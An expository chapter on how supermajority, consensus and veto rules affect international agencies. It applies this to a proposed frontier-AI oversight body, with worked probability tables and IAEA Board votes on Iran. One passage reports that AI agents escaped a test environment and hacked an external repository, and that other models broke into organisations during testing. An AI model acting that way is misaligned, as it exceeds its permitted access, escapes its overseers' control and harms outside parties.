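# Supermajority and consensus thresholds as brakes on international agency action

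## What a voting threshold does and why an AI agency would need one

A voting threshold is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. States create international agencies by treaty to do a common job, such as checking nuclear material or policing a ban on chemical weapons, and these agencies have different thresholds. Some let a simple majority decide for all members, some require two-thirds, and others act only if no member objects. Most early international bodies required unanimity because governments held that other states could not bind a sovereign state against its will. Majority voting came in largely through the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, whose tasks were narrow enough that governments could accept losing an occasional vote.

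### The organs of an agency and what they vote on

A typical agency has a conference, a board and a secretariat. Every member state sits in the conference, which usually meets once a year to approve the budget, admit new members and vote on changes to the founding treaty. The board is smaller, meets more often and handles most of the contentious cases. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, the board has 35 members, some of which hold their seats because their nuclear industries are advanced. The secretariat is the permanent staff of inspectors, scientists and administrators, led by a director-general.

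Much of an agency's work never reaches a vote. Inspectors make their scheduled visits, laboratories analyse samples, and the director-general reports the results. A vote is needed when someone must decide on the members' behalf whether to adopt a new standard, order an unscheduled inspection, declare that a state has broken its obligations, suspend that state, or take the case to the UN Security Council. A threshold therefore slows only the decisions that the treaty puts to a vote. If the drafters leave a kind of inspection to the director-general alone, the voting rule does not affect it.

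### One tally under several rules

A hypothetical board has ten members, A to J, with one vote each. Member A proposes sending inspectors to a plant in J. Members A to E vote yes, I and J vote no, and F, G and H attend but abstain. With these votes, the voting rule determines whether the inspectors go.

A voting rule has to set both a threshold and a counting base, the group of members from which the threshold is calculated. Many agencies count only members that vote yes or no, which treaties call members "present and voting". If three of ten members abstain, the base is then seven. Other agencies count all ten, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. A simple majority means more yes than no votes, or more than half of the counting base. A supermajority is any higher threshold, such as two-thirds or three-quarters.

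| Rule | What the proposal needs | Result with 5 yes, 2 no, 3 abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of those voting yes or no | 4 of 7 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of those voting yes or no | 5 of 7 | Passes |
| Three-quarters of those voting yes or no | 6 of 7 | Fails |
| Simple majority of all members | 6 of 10 | Fails |
| Two-thirds of all members | 7 of 10 | Fails |
| Unanimity | No member votes no | Fails |
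| Simple majority of those voting, with a veto for J | 4 of 7, and J does not vote no | Fails |

The proposal passes under the two-thirds rule, which counts only yes and no votes, but fails under the simple majority rule, which counts all members. Someone who reads only the fraction in a treaty can therefore misjudge how hard it is to pass a proposal. The counting base also changes the effect of abstaining. F, G and H can abstain to let the inspection happen without endorsing it when only yes and no votes count, or to block it without openly siding with J when all members count.

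A quorum is the minimum number of members who must be present for a vote to be valid. If this board's quorum is six, the remaining seven members can still decide after F, G and H walk out. If the quorum is eight, their walkout would prevent any vote.

Unanimity, in the sense used here, is a vote that fails if any member votes no; abstentions do it no harm. Consensus involves no vote at all. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and if no member formally does, the board has adopted the text, so a tally cannot show whether consensus exists. I and J may both dislike the inspection, but if neither wants to be seen blocking it, it goes ahead. (Chairs have occasionally declared consensus over an objection, which makes their role more than clerical.)

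A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision alone. Under unanimity every member has one, while in the UN Security Council only the five permanent members do. Weighted voting can also create a veto. The International Monetary Fund weights votes largely by the size of members' economies and requires 85% for its most important changes, so the United States, which holds more than 15% of the votes, can block those changes by itself. Where no single member can block a proposal, what matters is the size of the blocking minority, the smallest group that can. On the invented board, a two-thirds rule counted over all members gives a blocking minority of four, so J can block a proposal if three other members just abstain.

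The default outcome is what happens if the members cannot agree. For the plant in J, the default is no inspection, which suits J. Drafters can change the default with a reversed threshold, under which a measure takes effect unless a stated share of members votes to stop it. If A's request stood unless two-thirds of all members rejected it, J would need seven votes to block the inspection. It has two, so the inspection would go ahead.

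### Wrongful action and wrongful inaction

The ten members vote without knowing whether J is hiding something. If J has complied with everything, an inspection may expose its commercial secrets for no good reason, and a finding of breach could bring sanctions on an innocent state. This is wrongful action, in which the agency acts when it should not. If J is cheating and the proposal fails, the agency leaves a violation unanswered. This is wrongful inaction, which also includes responding too late to matter.

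Raising the threshold generally makes wrongful action rarer and wrongful inaction more common, though by how much depends on how well informed and independent the voters are. The default outcome also matters, because deadlock blocks a measure under an ordinary rule but lets it through under a reversed threshold. Wrongful action hurts the accused member, which can refuse to join the agency or later leave it. Wrongful inaction hurts everyone the violation endangers, some of whom may have no seat on the board.

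### The call for an AI institution

These choices became relevant to artificial intelligence on 21 September 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal about frontier models, the most capable AI systems, during the UN General Assembly in New York. The signatories of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) ask companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to look into founding an international body that would write standards, make it possible to check that developers follow them, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI system,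 not a voting threshold.

Recent incidents prompted the appeal. In July, OpenAI said its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, and Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had broken into other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times article *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the appeal, according to the official count in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The list stayed open, and by mid-October one commentator put it at more than 30 countries. A day after the launch, the United States, China, the United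 Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Russia had not signed either, so the launch list included none of the Security Council's permanent members. Most of the companies that build the leading models are American or Chinese. An agency without those two governments would have little to verify, and both would presumably want to know before joining how many other members it would take to outvote them.

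The appeal creates no agency, sets no capability thresholds and binds nobody, as the Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and it does not specify how the institution would make decisions. Yet each proposed task requires a decision on which members could split. Somebody has to adopt the standards, and a government whose companies would fail them has a reason to vote no. Verification requires somebody to send evaluators into a laboratory and somebody to judge what they find. Before the institution can convene states, somebody must establish that a model has crossed the capability threshold, unless the treaty makes the meeting automatic.

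The two initiators have also left open where the institution would sit. Støre compared it to the IAEA, A News reported. Stubb told Politico that he too would prefer an IAEA-like body inside the UN, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it carried a UN label. Støre hoped that the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 would take it up, since both are more focused than the UN. DCNews relayed the remarks in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The choice of forum would affect how many states make up a two-thirds majority, which is 129 of the UN's 193 members but five of the G7's seven.

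The UN already has a forum for discussing AI governance and a panel that assesses evidence on AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report there. Neither body conducts inspections, so neither has had to settle how many states must agree to order one.

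### Objections to a central overseer

Konstantinos Komaitis doubts that a central institution is the right model. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026), he supports the appeal's demands for testing and independent evaluation but would build that capacity from the bottom up. His precedent is the Internet, where one body writes technical standards, others allocate numbers regionally, another coordinates names, and none runs the whole. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, response teams multiplied, and in 1990 they formed a forum, FIRST, to share what they learned. Governments and companies did not set up a world cybersecurity authority. Komaitis wants national AI safety institutes to grow in the same way, with common evaluation methods, accreditation and controlled access to models.

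Komaitis concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the Internet was, and this weakens the analogy more than he allows. Network operators shared warnings because each wanted the worm off its own machines. A developer or government that is ahead in AI may gain by hiding a dangerous result, and a network of institutes has no obvious way to make it give access. A network would also still need some voting rules, because someone must agree on the common methods and decide which institutes qualify. But Komaitis does show that much useful testing could go on without a central board's permission, which would leave fewer decisions for a threshold to delay.

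Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while AI companies carried on. He said the EU and the US government could already enforce existing European law and laws against computer hacking, according to the cash.ch article *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His argument is about founding an agency, but the same complaint would apply to slow voting within an established one.

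Other critics want the proposal to go further. A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal, asks for mandatory risk registries, an emergency mechanism and an independent technical body. That body would be modelled on the one that serves the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, where members approve country assessments by "consensus minus one". Under that rule, no single country, including the one assessed, can block an assessment. The article also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who gave the American position to the Security Council in September: "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand."

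### Developments to December 2026

The diplomacy that followed moved towards cooperation among national authorities. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and companies for a remote meeting. The signatories of the resulting text, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They cite the September appeal, promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of results, and place the oversight of safety standards with "competent national authorities".

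The British and Japanese prime ministers and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined the meeting, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, though their countries were not among the six. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reported in *International security of the AI* (2026). Libnanews also found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's communiqué. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

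Britain says it will put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027. On 12 November it agreed with Norway to work towards more compatible international AI governance, though their statement creates no legal obligations (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). As of December 2026 no international AI agency existed, and the voting rules for one were still undecided.

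Do high thresholds mainly protect states from abusive decisions by international agencies, or mainly stop those agencies from acting when they should? For each decision an AI agency would have to take, which threshold would be suitable, which members should it be counted over, and what should happen if the vote falls short?

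## How a higher threshold trades wrongful action against wrongful inaction

The classic work on choosing a voting threshold is *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a self-interested person would pick before knowing what the votes would be about. They were thinking of a state's constitution. Governments drafting a treaty face much the same choice, but they already know a good deal about who will vote against whom.

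### The two curves

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the sixth chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock describe two costs to each member that change with the number of members who must agree. One, the "external cost", is the harm a member expects from decisions that others make against its interests. It is highest when any one member can commit the whole group. Their example is a town where any resident may order repairs to his own street, paid for by the property tax. Each resident weighs the full benefit against only a small share of the cost, so the town spends far too much on roads. Fewer such repairs go ahead if two residents must agree, and fewer still if three must. Under unanimity the external cost falls to zero, because nobody consents to a decision that harms him.

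The "decision-making cost", the time and effort of reaching agreement, rises slowly at first as the threshold increases, and then very fast. Buchanan and Tullock explain why in *The Costs of Decision-Making*. Under a simple majority, a member that asks too much for its vote gets nothing, because the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity the others need every vote, so any member can hold out for the whole gain. Buchanan and Tullock cite a zoning rule in some municipalities that lets the owners of a fifth of the neighbouring properties stop a change in the use of a plot. A single stubborn owner has little to gain from refusing a fair offer, because he may not find enough allies to block the change. Getting the consent of 80% therefore takes much less time and effort than getting everyone's.

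Adding the two curves gives the total cost of each threshold, and this member should want the threshold with the lowest total for this type of decision. The argument gives no special reason to choose one half over any other fraction. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason why either curve should bend sharply at the midpoint, so on their account 51% is hardly better than 49%.

The lowest point depends mainly on how much a bad decision could hurt. For decisions that take away property or other established rights, the external cost stays high until the threshold is close to unanimity. For fire safety or mosquito control it drops early, so a lower threshold is enough. Members can also accept a lower threshold if a measure has to fall on all of them alike, because each then has less to fear from the others. For example, a vote to inspect every large data centre once a year is less threatening than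 a vote to inspect one in a named country.

A member also compares the total with what it would lose if there were no common decisions. Joining may be worthwhile only within a range of thresholds. Below that range the member is too afraid of being outvoted, and above it the bargaining uses up the gain. A government considering a draft AI treaty might accept a simple majority for the format of incident reports, insist on three-quarters before inspectors could examine a company's unreleased models, and refuse to submit military systems under any voting rule.

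However, the curves do not correspond exactly to wrongful action and wrongful inaction. A cheating state expects an external cost from an accurate inspection, so it would want a high threshold. The decision-making curve is closer to wrongful inaction, since Buchanan and Tullock include in it the value of bargains that members never strike. But both curves reflect what a member would like, and a rule that every member likes could still be bad at finding violations.

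The theory also assumes that members cannot foresee their own role. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players agreeing on the rules of a game before the cards are dealt, and they concede that the analysis has little relevance to a society divided into permanent camps, one of which has the upper hand when the rules are written. An AI agency would start out close to that condition. The United States and China know that inspectors would mostly visit their companies, and most other governments know that they have no such companies. Some uncertainty remains, since a country without a leading laboratory in 2026 could have one in 2036, but it is small enough that the two groups could agree about the shape of both curves and still want different thresholds. Very diverse groups are also the hardest case in the theory. Their members fear one another's decisions and so want high thresholds, but they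 also find it hard to reach the agreement that high thresholds require. Buchanan and Tullock advise such groups to make fewer decisions collectively.

### Fifteen members judging an accusation

An invented example can show how often a board gets the facts wrong. The board has fifteen members, all of whom vote. Each member votes to act with probability 0.8 if the accused state has broken its obligations. Because the evidence is ambiguous, each still votes to act with probability 0.3 if the state has not. The members decide independently. The chance that at least *k* of them vote to act is the sum, for every *j* from *k* to 15, of C(15, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(15 − *j*), where *p* is 0.8 or 0.3 and C(15, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of fifteen.

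| Votes needed | Wrongful action (innocent state, measure passes) | Wrongful inaction (real violation, measure fails) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 (two-thirds) | 0.4% | 6.1% |
| 12 (four-fifths) | 0.01% | 35% |
| 15 (unanimity) | about 1 in 70 million | 96% |

Raising the threshold from eight votes to ten prevents more than nine-tenths of the wrongful actions but causes the board to miss about six more violations in every hundred. Raising it from ten to twelve prevents very few more wrongful actions, because almost none remain, and the board then misses a third of all violations.

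The best threshold is the smallest number of yes votes at which the odds that the violation is real exceed the harm of wrongful action divided by the harm of wrongful inaction. Replacing one no vote with a yes vote multiplies those odds by (0.8 ÷ 0.3) × (0.7 ÷ 0.2), or about 9.3. If real and false accusations are equally common initially, the odds are 0.4 to 1 with eight yes votes, 3.7 to 1 with nine, 35 to 1 with ten and about 320 to 1 with eleven.

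If wrongful action and wrongful inaction are equally bad, nine votes is the best threshold. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means wrongful action is ten times as bad as wrongful inaction, the best threshold is ten votes, or two-thirds. Twelve votes makes sense only if wrongful action is more than about 320 times as bad, and unanimity only if it is more than about 260,000 times as bad. Eight votes is best when wrongful inaction is between 2.5 and 23 times as bad as wrongful action. The best threshold also depends on the share of accusations that are sound. If only one in eleven is, the board needs roughly one more vote than it otherwise would.

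These results are favorable to the board because they assume its members are well informed. Suppose instead that each member votes yes 60% of the time when a violation is real and 40% of the time when it is false. Blackstone's ratio then calls for eleven votes, a threshold at which the board misses 78% of real violations. Better evidence would help such a board far more than any change to its voting rule.

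### Allies, enemies and a shared mistake

Governments do not vote independently. Some will protect an ally whatever the inspectors find, and some will vote against a rival on any charge. In the next table, five of the fifteen members have a fixed vote and the other ten judge as before.

| Votes needed | Wrongful inaction if five always vote no | Wrongful action if five always vote yes |
|---|---|---|
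| 8 | 32% | 62% |
| 10 | 89% | 15% |
| 12 | 100% | 1% |
| 15 | 100% | below 0.001% |

A high threshold protects against a hostile bloc, as its defenders say. A false charge passes 62% of the time at eight votes and 15% at ten. But if five members always side with a cheating state, a two-thirds rule almost paralyses the board, because all ten others must then vote for the measure, which happens only 11% of the time. Both blocs may well sit on the same board. With five members always for, five always against and five judging the evidence, a threshold of eight leads to wrongful action 16% of the time and wrongful inaction 6% of the time, compared with 0.2% and 67% at ten. On a board divided like this, the case for two-thirds over a simple majority is much weaker than it looked in the first table.

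Members can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. Suppose that in one false case out of ten a forged or mistaken dossier circulates, and each member who reads it votes yes with probability 0.8, just as if the violation were real. Wrongful action then occurs in about 14% of false cases at a threshold of eight votes, 10% at ten and 6% at twelve. Raising the threshold reduces wrongful action only slowly, since the same dossier misleads the additional members whose votes are required.

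*When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on collective judgment, explains why a court might acquit a defendant whom every judge votes to convict. If someone may have bribed or intimidated the judges, a unanimous conviction looks much the same whether the court is honest or compromised, and a few dissents become a sign of honesty. Standard models instead treat each additional vote to convict as further evidence of guilt. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which by tradition acquitted when the vote to convict was unanimous. No international agency is likely to copy that practice, but an agency whose members all rely on the same two or three intelligence services has reason to ask where a large majority got its information.

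### Voters who take the rule into account

The analysis so far assumes that every undecided member votes on its own reading of the evidence, whatever the threshold. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) dropped that assumption for juries and found that juries can convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under other rules.

In their model, each juror receives a private clue that points to guilt or innocence and is sometimes misleading. The clues are independent, the jurors all want the right verdict and require the same degree of certainty to convict, nobody speaks before the vote, and conviction requires unanimity. A juror whose clue points to innocence can change the outcome only if all the others have voted to convict. If they have, they have probably seen signs of guilt, and their clues together outweigh hers, so she has a reason to vote guilty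 against her own evidence. The other jurors can reason in the same way, which makes a guilty vote weaker evidence of what any of them saw. In equilibrium, jurors whose clues point to innocence sometimes vote to convict and sometimes vote to acquit.

An example with six jurors shows the size of the effect. Each juror's clue is right 70% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not. In equilibrium under unanimity, a juror whose clue points to innocence votes to convict about 65% of the time.

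| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, jurors follow their clues | 0.07% | 88% |
| Unanimity, jurors vote strategically | 19% | 48% |
| Four votes of six | 7% | 26% |

With strategic jurors, unanimity produces more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than the four-vote rule, under which jurors gain nothing by departing from their clues. Enlarging the jury does not help unanimity either. The same calculation gives wrongful conviction rates of 14% for three jurors, 19% for six and 21% for twelve. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later paper on the same model, calls this failure of larger juries to eliminate wrongful convictions under unanimity the "Jury Paradox".

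Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested this experimentally in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They gave subjects in groups of three or six private information about which of two states held, then asked them for decisions equivalent to conviction or acquittal. Some groups needed a majority to convict and others unanimity, and some could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted to convict against their own information, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But contrary to their prediction, groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

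For the groups that voted without deliberating, the experimenters could explain both findings with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes err. This explanation makes sense under unanimity, where one mistaken vote to acquit frees the defendant. The experiment confirms that voters respond to the threshold, but it does not support the claim that unanimity makes wrongful convictions more common.

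Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, relaxes two of the assumptions by allowing discussion before the vote and a mistrial if the jury splits. A lone vote to acquit then leads to a new trial instead of freeing the defendant, so a juror's vote can matter when everyone else wants to acquit as well as when everyone else wants to convict. An agency board resembles Coughlan's jury more than the original one because its members talk for weeks, often share their evidence, and can bring a failed proposal back at the next session.

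Governments also lack the common aim that the model and its critics assume jurors share, since some do not want the right verdict at all. The jurors' strategic reasoning could still apply in a milder form, with states that cannot test AI models themselves voting yes because states that can test them voted yes. The extra votes required by a high threshold would then add fewer independent opinions than their number suggests.

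### Coleman's power of a body to act

All these calculations rely on guesses about how members behave. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, offered a measure that depends on the rule alone. It is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a proposal. A body of *n* members has 2^*n* combinations. For fifteen members that makes 32,768, of which 50% pass at a threshold of eight, 15% at ten and 1.8% at twelve, while only one passes at fifteen.

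Coleman judged that the UN Security Council's rules had nearly immobilised it from the start and that its later enlargement reduced its power to act still further. The count is easy to reproduce. The original Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so a proposal needed the five plus at least two of the other six. That gives 57 combinations out of 2,048, or 2.8%. Since the enlargement of the 1960s, the Council has had fifteen members and needed nine votes, which gives 848 out of 32,768, or 2.6%. (In practice an abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision, so the real figure is somewhat higher.)

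An alliance within a body can make the body more or less able to act, depending on the alliance's own voting rule. If five of the fifteen members all vote the way a majority of the five prefers, the share of combinations that reach ten votes rises from 15% to 31%. If the five vote yes only when all of them agree, and otherwise all vote no, the share falls to 2%. A regional group that settles its common position by consensus can thus bring a board with a formal two-thirds rule close to requiring unanimity.

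Researchers have since applied the measure to the EU Council's qualified majority. Coleman acknowledged that the rules alone do not predict behaviour. Counting all combinations equally assumes that members vote independently, each with a 50% chance of voting yes. The fifteen-member board reaches ten votes in 15% of combinations, but if a violation is real and each member is 80% likely to vote yes, it reaches ten votes 94% of the time. The measure is best for comparing rules for the same body, and it cannot distinguish a blocked abuse from a blocked response to a violation.

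### Bargaining, payments and leaving

The calculations also treat the proposal as fixed. In a real negotiation, its sponsors rewrite it until enough members agree, so a high threshold may produce a weaker measure where the models show none. For example, the agency might inspect with three weeks' notice, or make a finding of "concern" where the evidence supported a finding of breach. A tally of decisions would count either result as action. Buchanan and Tullock do model bargaining, and they point out that a series of small exchanges leaves less to fight over than one large one. That suggests splitting a contested package into steps, though the extra time would also help a cheating state.

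In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that if bargaining cost nothing, there would be no rational case for abandoning unanimity, because members who gained from a measure could compensate those who lost, and any measure worth having would pass. Such side payments work for deciding who pays for a laboratory, but they work badly for deciding whether a state has cheated, because the accused can pay too. On the fifteen-member board, a real violation attracts twelve yes votes on average. To defeat the measure, the accused must then turn five of those votes if the threshold is eight, three if it is ten, and one if it is twelve. A higher threshold therefore makes it more expensive to buy a false finding of cheating, but less expensive to block a true one.

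Buchanan and Tullock first assume that nobody can leave the group, then relax this assumption. If people can move to another town, a bad decision can harm them no more than moving would cost, and they won't spend more than that on haggling. Both cost curves fall, and the choice of threshold matters less. Withdrawing from a treaty protects an innocent state in the same way. But a guilty government can also withdraw. This ends the inspections, and unlike a family that moves to another town, the government does not come under new rules. Governments that an agency cannot do without, which for AI means the United States and China, can therefore get their way by threatening to leave, whatever the threshold.

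## The IAEA Board, which seeks consensus but can decide by simple majority

The IAEA's Board of Governors tries to agree without voting, but no rule requires consensus. If its members fail to agree, a simple majority of those voting can make almost any decision, including finding that a state has broken its nuclear obligations and reporting that state to the UN Security Council. Many people assume that the Board can act only by consensus, and *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an account of the November 2026 session by the Iranian news agency ABNA, even has a heading about a "Chinese and Russian veto". China and Russia have a veto in the Security Council, but each has only one vote on the Board and can do no more alone than prevent consensus.

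### What the rules of procedure require

Rule 36 of the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* lists the decisions that need two-thirds of the members present and voting. The main ones are setting the amount of the budget, appointing the director-general, changing the rules themselves, and reopening a proposal within four months of a decision on it. Under Rule 37, a simple majority of those present and voting decides everything else. Abstentions do not count as votes under Rule 38, and a tie defeats the proposal.

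Abstentions can still change a result. In July 2009 the Board chose Yukiya Amano of Japan as director-general by 23 votes to 11, with one abstention. He needed two-thirds of the 34 votes cast, which came to just under 23. If the abstaining governor had voted no, Amano would have needed 24 votes and the post would have stayed open.

The quorum is two-thirds of the governors, or 24. Abstaining governors count toward the quorum, so in theory a resolution could pass by one vote to none with 23 abstentions.

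Rule 37 also allows a simple majority to add to the kinds of decision that need a two-thirds majority. This does little for an accused state's allies, because if they could win that vote they could probably defeat the resolution itself. Under Rule 33, if the Board rejects a resolution, its sponsors cannot bring it back for four months unless two-thirds of those voting agree, so they have good reason to count their votes beforehand.

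The Board's rules would let it go from a report to a finding within a week. It holds five regular sessions a year, as InDepthNews notes, but any member can call an extra one, normally at 72 hours' notice, and sponsors need only circulate a draft the day before the meeting.

### Who has a seat

When a simple majority can decide, the Board's membership matters a great deal. The outgoing Board designates 13 of the 35 members, chiefly the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22 by region. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces this arrangement to a group of twelve states that worked on the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, in 1956. They considered boards of 16 to 24 members and settled on 23. Israel objected to "so tortuous a method for the selection of its governing body", and India warned that the industrial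 countries would dominate the Board and recreate a colonial situation. The designated seats probably made majority voting easier for the nuclear powers to accept, since they would always be on the Board to argue and vote, even if they were sometimes outvoted.

The Board reached its present size in 1990, when an amendment that made room for China took effect. In 1999 the General Conference approved an enlargement to 43 members, but it has still not come into force. Amendments need ratification by two-thirds of all the agency's members, so a government that never gets round to ratifying has the same effect as one that refuses. This makes changing the Board's membership much harder than condemning a state, which the Board can do by simple majority.

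### How consensus became the custom

The Board's early years were full of Cold War disputes. In 1961 the Soviet Union unsuccessfully opposed the appointment of Sigvard Eklund, a Swede, as director-general. From the mid-1960s Washington and Moscow shared an interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and their delegations increasingly settled difficult texts between themselves before meetings. Other governments adopted the practice, which diplomats came to call the "spirit of Vienna". The chair sounds out members privately and adjusts the draft before the meeting.

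The General Conference also seeks consensus, as Mayhew describes in *The IAEA General Conference*. Sponsors circulate drafts over the summer. If talks stall, the chair may ask a few interested states to work out wording, and the president may "stop the clock" at midnight on the last day so that bargaining can continue. If that fails, members may fall back on a text from an earlier year. Many diplomats regard consensus as the mark of a good conference, but Mayhew adds that members have voted more often in contentious periods.

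When the Board acts by consensus, a government that buys oil from the accused state and weapons from its accusers does not have to choose between them in public. The accused state can influence the wording and then accept the text without looking defeated. Consensus also helps the agency's inspectors, who need the state to give them access, because the state cannot easily dismiss a text as the work of a hostile camp if nobody objected to it.

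Seeking consensus usually produces a weaker text. In November 2003 the director-general reported that Iran had concealed sensitive nuclear work for 18 years. The United States wanted the Board to formally find Iran in non-compliance, meaning that it had broken its safeguards agreement, which required it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and did not want to lose the deal. The Board adopted a text that deplored the breaches but made no finding of non-compliance and did not report the matter to the Security Council. The Board adopted every resolution on Iran between September 2003 and August 2005 without a vote.

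### What a vote changes

Governors vote by show of hands unless one of them asks for a roll call, which records each vote by name. Meetings are private by default, but diplomats usually tell reporters the result within hours. A government that would have stayed silent under consensus must therefore take a visible position, and both sides lobby for its vote. Before the November 2024 vote, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, telephoned his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan, all Board members, according to Iran International, and Burkina Faso went on to vote no.

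A resolution with 19 yes votes fails only if at least 19 members vote no, so Iran could not have defeated it by persuading the others to abstain. Voting also lets the sponsors keep stronger wording, because they don't need the most reluctant member's agreement.

A resolution passed by vote lacks the appearance of unity, and the accused state can exploit this. When the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, Iran's mission in Vienna complained that members had "nonconsensually adopted" a political resolution (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The complaint has no force under the rules, but it appeals to the custom of consensus and implies that a text passed by vote has less authority.

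### The votes on Iran

The Board first voted on Iran on 24 September 2005, after Iran had restarted a uranium conversion plant that it had agreed to keep idle. India joined the Western states in voting yes, Venezuela alone voted no, and the 12 abstentions included Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa (IAEA, 2005).

| Date | Yes | No | Abstained | Members voting no | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
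| 24 September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Venezuela | Found Iran in non-compliance |
| 4 February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela | Reported Iran to the Security Council |
| 8 June 2022 | 30 | 2 | 3 | China, Russia | Called on Iran to resolve questions about undeclared sites |
| 17 November 2022 | 26 | 2 | 5 | China, Russia | Called cooperation "essential and urgent" |
| 5 June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | China, Russia | Repeated the demand and raised the prospect of a full assessment |
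| 21 November 2024 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia | Asked the director-general for that assessment |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia | Found Iran in non-compliance |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | China, Niger, Russia | Asked for an account of the uranium stock and access to bombed sites |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | China, Niger, Russia | Told Iran to declare its remaining stock and let inspectors verify it |
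| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | China, Niger, Russia | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

The Board also censured Iran by vote in 2009, 2011, 2012 and 2020. Some rows add up to fewer than 35 because members were absent or could not vote. Venezuela was not allowed to take part in June 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks, diplomats say*), presumably because of unpaid contributions.

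The yes votes fell from 30 in June 2022 to 19 in November 2024, when the Board condemned Iran for the second time in five months (Stars and Stripes, 2024). They were still at 19 for the June 2025 finding, according to kumasi.city's *IAEA Board Condemns Iran For Nuclear Non-Compliance*, and have since recovered to 23. Some of this movement reflects changes in the Board's membership, because elected members serve for two years. The lost support went almost entirely into abstentions, which do not count against a resolution. All ten resolutions would also have passed with a threshold of two-thirds of the votes cast, but seven would have failed if they had needed two-thirds of all 35 members.

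### North Korea, Syria and the time each case took

The Board has reported three states to the Security Council in contested cases. Iran and North Korea each went there twice.

| Case | Evidence reached the agency | Finding of non-compliance | Report to the Security Council | Vote on the report (yes–no–abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, first report | Mid-1992 | 1 April 1993 | Same day | 28–2–4 |
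| North Korea, second report | December 2002 | 12 February 2003 | Same day | 31–0–2 |
| Iran, first report | August 2002 | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 | 27–3–5 |
| Syria | April 2008 | 9 June 2011 | Same day | 17–6–11 |
| Iran, second report | 2018 | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026 | 23–3–8 |

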